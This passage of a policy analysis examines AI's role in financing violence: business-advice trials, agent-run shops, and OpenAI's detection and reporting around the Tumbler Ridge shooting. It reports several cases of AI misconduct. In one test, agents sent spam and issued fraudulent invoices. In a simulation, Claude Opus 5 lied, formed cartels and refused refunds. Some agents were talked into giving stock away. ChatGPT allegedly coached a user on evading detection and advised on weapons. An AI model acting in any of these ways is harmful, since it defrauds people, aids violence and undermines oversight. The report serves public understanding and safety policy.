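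Alexe describes what agents can do and how such a system would work. She notes that legitimate traders already use similar software, but she doesn't identify an agent that handled money for either group. She also says that some terrorist organisations turned to automation after the authorities closed major laundering services in December 2025. Her article appeared on 28 January 2026, which left little time to collect evidence of that change.

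Payments can be automated without a language model. Traders used simple programs to send payments according to fixed rules long before AI agents existed, and a competent programmer in an armed group could write one. An agent might adapt better when something goes wrong, or let a person without programming skills set up the system. Either would increase the group's capabilities, but rapid, regular payments don't prove that a group used an agent, because an ordinary program or several people working in shifts could also send them.

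The claim is still plausible as a prediction, given how quickly agents have improved. A group might hesitate to give an agent control of its funds, since an error could send money to the wrong place and no bank could reverse the payment. But a group that handles many small donations might decide that the time saved was worth the risk.

To confirm that a violent group has used an AI agent to raise money, investigators would need to link specific payments to the agent's instructions or logs, perhaps from a seized computer or a provider's records. Cryptocurrency networks publicly record payments, but not whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent initiated them.

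## Can a model's advice build a venture that attracts investment?

A successful company can earn more than most appeals for donations, and investors may put money in before it has earned anything. If a language model could help an ordinary person build such a company, it could in principle help someone who wanted the money for an attack. For that to happen, the model would have to write a good business plan or pitch, its advice would have to improve a real business, and investors would have to put in more money as a result. There is fairly good evidence that models write plans investors like, mixed evidence that their advice improves businesses, and very little evidence that it brings in more investment. No public source appears to describe an attack funded by a venture built on a model's advice.

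### Writing the plan

In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) compared plans written by GPT-3.5 with plans from founders who had applied to a European accelerator, a programme that gives start-ups money and mentoring. They randomly chose five applications the accelerator had accepted and five it had rejected. For each one, they gave the model the founder's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. In February 2024, 250 people with investment experience each rated ten plans without knowing which the model had written.

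The model's plans did slightly better than the founders'. The evaluators recommended accepting about 62% of the model's plans and 57% of the founders'. They put their likelihood of investing at about 49 out of 100 for the model's plans and 47 for the founders'. The gain came from applications that the accelerator had rejected, where the likelihood rose by almost six points. For applications it had accepted, the model's version did no better. The researchers had corrected the founders' spelling and grammar, so cleaner English doesn't explain the difference.

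GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model would probably write better plans. But the evaluators risked no money, and real investors turn down the great majority of the plans they see, so an average likelihood near 50% doesn't predict what they would do. The founders had also identified the problem to solve, which may be the hardest part of a plan.

A fluent AI-written plan can also contain errors, such as a wrong price or an invented product, and Zhao, Pineda and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Beyond the Screen* that these can affect whether an entrepreneur gets a loan. They had 14 people at workshops in Maryland check their plans in groups, using a tool that linked each generated claim to the entrepreneur's original input. A dishonest founder might not mind an invented product, but would have trouble if an investor asked to see it.

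### Making a real business do better

The best-known trial of AI business advice took place in Kenya from May to November 2023. Researchers recruited 640 small business owners, including car wash operators and food sellers, and gave half of them access to a GPT-4 business adviser through WhatsApp. The others received an online training guide. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who were doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who were doing well may have gained more than 15%.

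*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains this split. Both groups of owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. The weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which cost them more than the extra business brought in. The stronger owners chose ideas that suited their situation. One car-wash owner, for example, began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

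A newer model might give fewer bad suggestions, especially if it could look up local prices and competitors. But if the owner's judgement matters this much, someone who has never run a business can't count on a model to make up for their inexperience.

A more recent trial found much larger effects, though it tested something different. Kim, Kim and Koning's *Mapping AI into Production* (2026) studied 515 start-ups in an accelerator run by the business school INSEAD. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, explains that every firm received access to leading models and technical training. The treatment group attended workshops on how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the control group attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* gives the group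 sizes as 255 and 260, and the period as ten weeks.

The treated firms found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times that of the control group. One start-up built an automated system that checked compliance and priced bids. The company went from no revenue to $40,000, with four paying customers, and hired no technical staff.

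The largest revenue gains were at the 90th percentile and above, so the typical firm may have gained much less than the average. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 90 firms earn $1,000 each and ten earn $50,000 each. If the top ten increase their revenue to $103,000 each and the other 90 earn the same as before, the group's total revenue rises to about 1.9 times its original level.

These companies were also already promising. More than half had customers, and about a third had raised outside capital. The trial is good evidence that capable founders can earn more when people teach them where to use AI. Both groups had the models, so the trial doesn't show how either would have done without them. It shows even less about a beginner who simply follows a chatbot's advice.

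More trials are under way. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson et al., 2026) describes giving entrepreneurs in Kampala a model that acts as a mentor. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera et al., 2026) describes a trial with a final survey planned for 2027. Both trials measure business performance. The Indonesian trial's main outcomes include sales, profits and employment, but not investment.

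### Getting investors to pay

A business that does better doesn't necessarily raise more outside money. In the INSEAD trial, the treated firms sought 39.5% less outside capital than the control group, a difference that Buteau puts at $220,000. That works out to an average of about $557,000 for the control firms and $337,000 for the treated firms. These amounts are what the founders hoped to raise, not what investors gave them. Kim and colleagues also report gains in investment, but like the revenue gains, these were largest among the most successful firms. AI may therefore help a few strong start-ups attract more investment while making the others less dependent on it.

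Investors also consider more than the plan. *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* describes an experiment that randomly varied the information investors saw about start-ups raising money. The average investor responded strongly to information about the founding team, but not to the firm's progress or to who had already invested. A model can't supply former colleagues who will vouch for a founder, even if it can make the founder's career sound better than it was.

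Models are better than people at predicting which projects will raise money. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), models correctly picked which of two projects raised more about 79% of the time, compared with 60% for the best human. The projects raised between $10 and almost $500,000. A user could use this ability to choose between several ideas, but the projects presumably differed in much more than the wording of their pitches. Spotting a weak project is also easier than turning it into a strong one.

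### Agents that run shops

Several experiments have gone beyond advice and put an agent in charge of a business. In 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. In the first phase, the agent lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes below cost. Anthropic's report on the experiment, *Project Vend*, concluded that the agent made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully, though it was good at finding suppliers of unusual products.

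Newer models and better tools improved the results. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), which covers the second phase, reports that loss-making weeks had largely stopped. One of the most effective changes was making the agent follow a procedure and check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less, because the second agent approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused.

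People still delivered the goods and stocked the shelves, and the agent had to check with a human before buying anything. It also remained easy to fool. It was ready to agree to an onion contract until an employee pointed out that the contract was illegal under American law. When Anthropic let reporters from *The Wall Street Journal* test the system, they persuaded it to give away its entire stock.

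Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, has since opened businesses that serve the public. In April 2026, a Gemini agent called Mona began running a Stockholm café with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Within about a month it had spent more than $16,000 and made $5,700 in sales. In November, the café was still losing money. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of them running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

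An AI-run shop in San Francisco has done no better. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an agent called Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease, hired the staff, and predicted a profit within three months. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that five months after opening, the shop had $60,000 left and people still had to approve Luna's decisions. A clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

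In the newest test, models ran businesses without human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five online businesses each on 30 November 2026. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a way to take payments. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money. The individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and a combined loss of about $2,700. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it spent little.

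Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so the test is weak evidence of how the businesses would have done after a year. Models do far better in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates running a vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. But the simulation provides customers who want to buy, whereas the real businesses had to find them. Across these experiments, the agents handled much of the paperwork of starting a business but mostly failed to find enough customers.

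### What happens when agents cheat

Andon Labs' rules kept its agents honest, and a criminal wouldn't impose such rules. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. After email providers blocked the agent running on Qwen 3.8, it sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. The organisers cancelled the invoices immediately, so nobody knows whether anyone would have paid.

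Dishonesty is sometimes profitable in simulations. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' finding that Claude Opus 5 made more money than any model it had tested until then, but also lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. The poor results of honest agents may therefore understate what a dishonest operator could earn. But billing strangers for nothing is ordinary fraud, which doesn't require a venture or an investor.

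### Agents that raised money for charity

AI Village, a project by AI Digest, gave agents their own computers and let the public watch them work. In spring 2025, four agents spent 30 days, about two hours a day, raising money for charity. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* describes how they chose a charity and set up a donation page. On the final day, their appeal *Last Chance to Make a Difference!* listed $1,481 from 17 supporters for one charity and $503 from nine for another. The total, $1,984, was 28% of their $7,000 goal.

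That would cover the cost of some European plots in Oftedal's study, but it is weak evidence that the agents were persuasive. The donors knew AI agents were asking, and the novelty may have attracted them. *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities* suggests that some may have given out of pity, and notes that the agents' appeal on one forum ended with no upvotes. Nobody ran a comparison campaign in which people raised money from the same audience for the same charities.

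A second campaign in 2026 used newer models and raised less. The donation page of AI Village (2026) showed $505 towards a goal of $5,000 for Doctors Without Borders. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, a post published under the name of one of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), explains that the human organisers had restricted unsolicited messages. The restriction probably reduced the number of people the agents reached, and the idea was no longer new, so the lower total doesn't show that agents have become worse at fundraising.

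Someone raising money for violence could ignore such restrictions and hide the agents' involvement, but they would also have to hide the purpose from most donors and the payment company. None of the experiments tested whether an agent could do that for long.

### How Aum Shinrikyo paid for its weapons

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest example of businesses helping to pay for a weapons programme, and it long predates language models. In March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The group had started in 1984 as a small yoga school. By the time of the attack, it had thousands of followers, and its businesses included restaurants and shops that sold cheap computers.

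These businesses had advantages that no adviser could have provided. Followers worked in them for little or no pay, and those who moved into the group's communes handed over their property, so Aum had little need for outside investors. In 1989 it gained legal status as a religious organisation, which brought tax benefits and made the authorities more reluctant to interfere.

Aum took about a decade to go from a yoga school to the subway attack. Its attempts to use biological weapons failed, even though it had recruited trained scientists and had the money for laboratories.

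A group like Aum could use a language model today to do its accounts, advertising and customer service with fewer people. Judging by the AI-run shops, it would still need people to serve customers and correct the agent's mistakes. The followers' loyalty would be harder to replace, because it provided cheap labour and kept thousands of people from leaving or going to the police. A small cell copying Aum would lack that workforce even with a chatbot, and would have little reason to spend years building a company when most plots cost less than a few months' wages.

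There is no public case in which a model's advice helped a venture pay for an attack, but this is weaker evidence against the risk than it may seem. Models capable of useful business advice have existed for only about three years, and a company can take longer than that to make money. Investigators who trace an attacker's funds to a business also have little reason to ask who wrote its business plan. But such a venture would leave company records, tax filings and former customers, so it would be harder to overlook than a conversation with a chatbot.

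### Why refusals can hardly screen business advice

A request for business advice is almost purely dual-use, because the harmful part is what the owner intends to do with the profits, which the owner need not mention.

Even an implausibly good filter would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that ten million people ask a provider for business advice, and 20 of them want the money for violence. A filter that detects 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 18 of them and about 100,000 honest users, so about one flagged user in 5,600 would be dangerous. A real filter would do much worse, because the requests contain no sign of the intended violence.

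A would-be attacker would also lose very little if the model refused to give business advice. Such advice is available from books, courses, accountants and government agencies, and the Kenyan owners who received a training guide did about as well on average as those with GPT-4. Refusing would hurt people like the stronger Kenyan owners, who seem to have benefited from GPT-4.

A model can still refuse when a request reveals a crime, for example when a user asks for false accounts to show investors or says the money will fund an attack. This would stop careless users and some frauds, but not the owner of a legal business who doesn't mention the attack.

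### What investors, banks and registers can catch

People outside the AI company, such as investors, can get information that a model lacks. Before investing, they can meet the founders, call their customers and compare the accounts with bank statements. These checks can expose an invented product or a false career, even if a model has described it convincingly. Many investors also require regular reports afterwards, which makes it harder for a founder to spend the company's money on something else.

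Investors have begun to use models for a first read of pitches. *DealsFlow* (Tang, Carson and Carson, 2026) describes a system at a British fund in which a model must cite evidence from the pitch for each rating, and ordinary code then combines the ratings and can only lower them. These constraints are meant to counter promotional language, which can inflate a model's scores. On older investments with known outcomes, the system had a 71% chance of ranking a randomly chosen failure below a randomly chosen survivor, compared with 68% for a model without the constraints. Both figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the system is designed to spot bad investments, so a profitable company with a violent owner could score well.

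Banks have to establish who controls an account, compare names with sanctions lists and report suspicious payments. They may notice that a company's payments don't fit its stated business, or that money is going to someone under sanctions, neither of which would be visible in a conversation with a model about marketing. Small payments that look like ordinary purchases will be much harder for them to detect.

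Company registers record who directs a firm and, in many countries, who owns it. This helps banks and investigators connect a business to a known person or to other companies. Registers are more useful when someone verifies the entries, but some have traditionally accepted what applicants wrote.

All these checks work best against false identities, invented businesses and unusual payments, but they are of little use against an owner with no criminal record who runs a real business, pays tax and takes an ordinary salary. Once the money is in the owner's private account, it looks like anyone else's wages, and the police would need evidence about the person rather than the company.

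## What do AI companies detect, block and report?

A business owner who plans to fund an attack may tell a chatbot what the profits are for, even if the company's accounts reveal little about it. The chatbot's provider can then learn of the plan before the police do, if its software picks out that conversation from millions of others. The best-documented example of a provider handling such an account is from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI banned a user there in June 2025 and decided not to tell the police, and she carried out a school shooting eight months later.

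### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure as of April. Software checks users' messages and behaviour for signs of rule-breaking. It includes classifiers, which sort text into categories, and reasoning models, which can assess longer exchanges. When the software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding messages and looks for a pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

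Banning a user closes their account, but they can open another with the same provider or a competitor, and the ban doesn't alert anyone who could intervene in person. Referring the user to the police gives officers a chance to visit them or remove a weapon, but it also gives the police the private conversations of someone who may have done nothing illegal.

### The decision in June 2025

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports that 27 people were wounded. It was Canada's deadliest school shooting in almost four decades, according to Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026).

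OpenAI described what it knew in a letter from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Its automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and human reviewers examined it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

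OpenAI staff disagreed about the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that, over several days, Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed telling the Canadian police, and management decided against it. This is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because a user can alarm experienced staff without naming a target or a date.

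Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT with a second account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but O'Leary acknowledges that the company found the second account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. It then gave that account to the police.

### Finding 1,000 people among a billion

The hindsight in this case is misleading, because reviewers in June 2025 were looking at one alarming account among many. An example with invented figures shows the difficulty. Suppose a provider has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are really planning an attack. Its filter catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

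true alarms = 0.9 × 1,000 = 900

false alarms = 0.001 × 999,999,000 ≈ 1,000,000

The share of flagged users who are planning an attack is therefore

900 / (900 + 999,999) ≈ 0.09%

That is about one in 1,100, even though the filter clears 99.9% of innocent users. If the provider reported every flag, the police would receive a million names and could do little with them.

Human review makes the list usable. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged user, reviewing them all takes about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 50 people, which a large company can afford. Deciding whom to report is harder, because the filter also flags novelists, frightened pupils and people with violent fantasies they will never act on.

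Suppose the provider can tell its reviewers to report either anything seriously worrying or only plans that look imminent. Under the first instruction, they would report 80% of the flagged planners and 1% of the other flagged users. Under the second, they would report 30% of the planners and 0.01% of the others.

| | Report serious worries | Report only imminent plans |
|---|---|---|
| Planners reported | 720 | 270 |
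| Innocent users reported | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 7% | 73% |
| Planners the police don't hear about | 280 | 730 |

The looser instruction leads to reports on 450 more planners and 9,900 more innocent people, or 22 innocent people for each extra planner. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on what happens after a report. A quiet conversation with a local officer is a small burden for a chance to prevent a massacre, but sending armed police to a mentally ill teenager's home can cause a death. Many of the 450 planners would never have attacked anyone, because planning is only one of several obstacles to an attack.

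No provider appears to have published actual figures for these rates. False alarms are particularly hard to count, because a flagged person who never attacks anyone may have been harmless or may have changed their mind.

### Imminent or merely serious

A requirement that danger be imminent works for emergencies, such as when a user writes that he is on his way to a school, but it works poorly for attacks planned over months. The boy in Pirkkala used ChatGPT for six months before he stabbed his classmates. If a provider waits until the danger is imminent, it may have only hours to find the user and contact the right police force, and the user may have stopped talking to the chatbot by then.

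OpenAI has since loosened its threshold for referring accounts. O'Leary says the company revised its criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. The new criteria allow for a user being dangerous without having discussed the target, means and timing in a chat. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

According to the letter, this work began "several months" earlier, which was before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the new rules took effect but had received no answer by the time the letter came out. The date matters because if the company had applied the looser criteria to recently banned accounts in the autumn of 2025, it might have told the police about Van Rootselaar while she was still planning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered a review of previously flagged accounts only after the shooting,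 according to Bélisle-Pipon (2026) in *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*. Altman apologised in April for the failure to alert the police.

OpenAI had earlier faced the opposite complaint. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes many users' anger when the company disclosed in 2025 that staff reviewed threatening conversations and could contact the police. Safety as well as privacy supports their objection, because people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. Someone with violent thoughts who fears a police visit may stop talking, or move to an unmonitored model that is less likely to suggest getting help. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, describes the dispute as a conflict between a developer's responsibility to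 report threats and its duty of confidentiality.

The country also matters, because a looser threshold for reporting users to the police may be defensible in Canada but dangerous elsewhere. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) answers to courts and elected ministers, but a global provider with a single rule on reporting "violence" would also have users in countries where the police treat dissidents as terrorists. A looser threshold is easier to defend if the provider decides in advance which forces it will contact and how much of a conversation it will hand over.

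AI companies can also take steps short of calling the police. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation with someone who seemed fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the account if this kept happening. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that parents who have linked their account to a teenager's already receive an alert if OpenAI closes the teenager's account for breaking the rules on violence. A parent can do more than a chatbot and may frighten the child less than a police officer would. But Van Rootselaar was 18 when she attacked, and her mother was her first victim, so warning a parent also carries risks.

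The same announcement restricts what ChatGPT will tell anyone about past mass attacks, including how the attackers obtained their equipment. OpenAI says it will withhold some of these details even if they are available elsewhere online. Constantin (2026) notes in *ChatGPT teen safety* that teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons. After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI had defended ChatGPT's answers partly on the grounds that the information was already public. The new rule is closer to CCDH's view that a chatbot should refuse such requests even if a search engine would provide the information. The limits apply regardless of the user's reasons, so historians and journalists will also lose access to some information.

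### What the companies publish

OpenAI said in the October announcement that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. According to O'Leary's letter, ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this is about one referral per million users, or fewer. OpenAI gave no breakdown by country or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter, so readers can't tell whether the new criteria increased referrals or how many of the people referred were dangerous.

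Other figures cover requests from governments. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 requests for account information without the content of chats in the first half of 2026, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224, 75 and 10, so each total roughly doubled or tripled. It disclosed data in response to only one of those ten emergency requests. OpenAI (2026) tells government agencies that it will disclose data if they have valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. These requests cover every kind of crime, and many probably come after the event, when the police already have a suspect.

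The same page lists 126,597 referrals to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse cases in the first half of 2026, more than 300 times the rate of OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, and software can recognise a known image by its digital fingerprint. Software cannot recognise an intention to kill in this way, so a reporting duty modelled on child protection would be much harder to carry out.

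Providers also publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and sound less foreign than traditional scams. Anthropic published similar accounts of the North Korean workers and the failed missile builders in Yemen. These accounts give investigators useful detail about methods. But because each company chooses which cases to publish, they can't show how common violent misuse is or what share of it the company catches.

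OpenAI has promised a fuller report in early 2027, with data and anonymised examples from the second half of 2026. The report would be most informative if it included the number of conversations at every stage, from automatic flags to referrals, and what the police found. Even then, OpenAI could count the cases it missed only when an attack or an arrest exposed them.

### What the lawsuits allege

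Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims had filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in federal court in California by September 2026. School staff and people who were students at the time of the shooting filed thirty more on 2 September, according to Chiang's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). The province of British Columbia then also sued. The survivors accuse OpenAI of a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

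The plaintiffs filed an amended complaint on 8 December, after Judge Jacqueline Corley allowed most of the chat logs to become public. OpenAI had asked her to keep them sealed, citing privacy, the continuing police investigation and a US law that limits the disclosure of electronic communications. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the provincial authorities had asked for secrecy.

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT engaged with Van Rootselaar's fantasies of mass violence for more than a year, advised her on firearms and on making an attack deadlier, and wrote imaginary news coverage of it. According to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026), the court documents say she had played out her attack dozens of times in these exchanges. The complaint says that after the ban she told ChatGPT, on her second account, that OpenAI had closed her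 first one for violent content, and that the chatbot coached her on avoiding detection. It allegedly told her that killing enough people would make her "infamous" and "worshipped". Its last message to her, on the day of the attack, was allegedly about the timing of school shootings.

The magazine *Mother Jones* had already published some of the conversations in September. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that the federal government said the conversations raised "serious questions" about OpenAI.

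The complaint also alleges that a team of threat-assessment and counterterrorism specialists urged OpenAI to report the first account, on which it says Van Rootselaar had identified herself as a teenager in Tumbler Ridge. If she did identify herself this way, the police would have had little trouble finding her. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) says the complaint describes two rejected recommendations to refer the account. According to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the September suits blamed the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, for overruling the specialists, which OpenAI denies. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI didn't hand over the chats because doing so would have exposed it to enormous legal claims. Internal messages from June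 2025 could confirm or refute that motive.

OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits in September, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). It argues that it had no duty to warn the police, and more details of this argument became public on 7 December. In some circumstances, a psychotherapist must act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI denies having the same duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

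Some differences between OpenAI and a therapist favor the company, and others count against it. A therapist has professional training, knows the patient and sees perhaps a few dozen people, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and never meets them. But once specialists have read and judged a user's conversations, as the complaint says happened here, the company can't claim it had no way of knowing. Therapists also don't usually give patients advice about firearms, and the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of aiding the attack as well as keeping quiet about it.

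OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Both sides could be right, since ChatGPT could have refused that often and still given harmful answers at other times. The number of refusals also weakens OpenAI's position in one respect, because so many are a strong warning sign about a user, as were the roughly one hundred that GAO's investigators received. If Van Rootselaar's were spread over 400 days, they averaged more than four a day.

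### How much did ChatGPT contribute?

The amended complaint in the Tumbler Ridge case quotes ChatGPT's answers as well as the user's questions, which makes the case more informative than most involving lone attackers. The clearest allegation of practical help is that ChatGPT helped the attacker solve a mechanical problem with a homemade weapon part that she is thought to have used in the attack. If the advice worked, it may have made the attack deadlier, though she might have found the same answer on a hobbyists' forum.

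Van Rootselaar may also have had human help. American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that she advised Van Rootselaar for months, agreed to livestream the attack, and agreed not to call the police even after learning of the first two killings. If this is true, her advice and encouragement overlapped with Van Rootselaar's use of the chatbot, and it will be hard to separate the two influences.

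Except for the weapon part, the allegations fit Varga's argument about encouragement better than the idea that chatbots serve as instruction manuals. A pupil can tell when her own school is busy without asking a language model. More than a year of imaginary attacks and promises of fame could have strengthened her resolve, though, like Chail, she may already have made up her mind. No court has yet tested the complaint's version of the chats or OpenAI's.

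### Florida

In a similar case, a woman has sued OpenAI in federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting.

Florida has also opened an investigation of OpenAI. State investigators can usually demand a company's records before deciding whether to bring a case, so they may learn how OpenAI's software assessed the attacker's conversations even if the court dismisses the private suit. If the software flagged nothing, the case concerns whether detection was good enough, whereas the Tumbler Ridge dispute is mostly about what OpenAI did after detection worked the first time.

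### Users whom a provider can't see

AI companies can't flag, ban or report someone who runs an open-weight model at home, and a user can also escape these measures by changing providers. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's filing, reports that in autumn 2025, after several cautious replies, Van Rootselaar complained about the new version of ChatGPT and said she would use a different AI tool. OpenAI says her use then fell by more than 90%, and offers this as evidence that its updates had made ChatGPT stricter. The drop may also mean that stricter safeguards sent a dangerous user to a company that knew nothing about the ban. OpenAI's published procedure covers new OpenAI accounts but not accounts with its competitors.

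Sharing bans between providers would help them block users like her and the Boko Haram units that switched between six chatbots. It would also spread mistakes: in the invented example, a user wrongly banned by one company could lose access to every major chatbot without knowing who had accused them. Companies could limit the damage by sharing only cases that a human investigator had confirmed and by letting users appeal.

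Monitoring also misses people who make only dual-use requests, and most fundraisers could limit themselves to those. Van Rootselaar was easy to detect because she wrote about violence for months. A reviewer might never have seen a more careful attacker's messages.

### Proposals and laws

Osman (2026) reports that Canadian ministers met OpenAI's representatives on 24 February 2026 and threatened to change the law if the company didn't quickly find better ways to alert the police. On the same day, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged two ministers to bring chatbots under a planned law on harmful online content. OpenAI responded in O'Leary's letter, promising a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of returning users. Altman later offered to report threats directly to the RCMP.

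Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University, argued in March that these offers were succeeding as a way to avoid regulation. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI never delivered the promised reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's third-quarter referrals show that it now contacts the police fairly regularly, but without a breakdown they don't show whether it has kept its promises to Canada. A law could at least require the company to publish the information needed to check this.

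A law requiring companies to report users would have to set the threshold for reporting and the penalties. If a company faced a large fine for every planner it missed but nothing for a false report, its lawyers would tell it to report almost every doubtful case. In the invented example, that would push it towards reporting the 10,000 innocent people, or many more. Lawmakers could reduce this pressure by punishing only failures to follow a reasonable procedure, and by requiring a human to review each case before the police receive it.

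The main American bill on terrorist use of AI, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, would require the Department of Homeland Security to produce an annual assessment of the threat from terrorist groups that use generative AI. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, sponsored the bill, and the House passed it in November 2025. It was still before a Senate committee when MeriTalk reported on it in spring 2026.

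The bill places a duty on the government but not on AI companies, so it would not have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025. An assessment limited to terrorist groups might overlook an attacker like Van Rootselaar, who belonged to no known group. The assessment could still be useful if the department can see classified cases and providers' records. An annual report based on news stories would have the same gaps as the public evidence.

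In a March 2026 request, Pfluger also asked GAO how federal agencies work with technology companies to detect and disrupt extremists' use of AI. GAO accepted the request but was still waiting for staff to become available. Senator Hassan promised hearings after GAO published its covert tests in November.

Most tests of violent misuse measure how a model answers, but they could also measure what the provider notices. Testers could open accounts that resemble Van Rootselaar's, escalate over several months, and return under a new name after a ban. They would record how long each flag, ban or referral took. They would also need to arrange with the police beforehand that officers wouldn't go to a tester's home after a referral.
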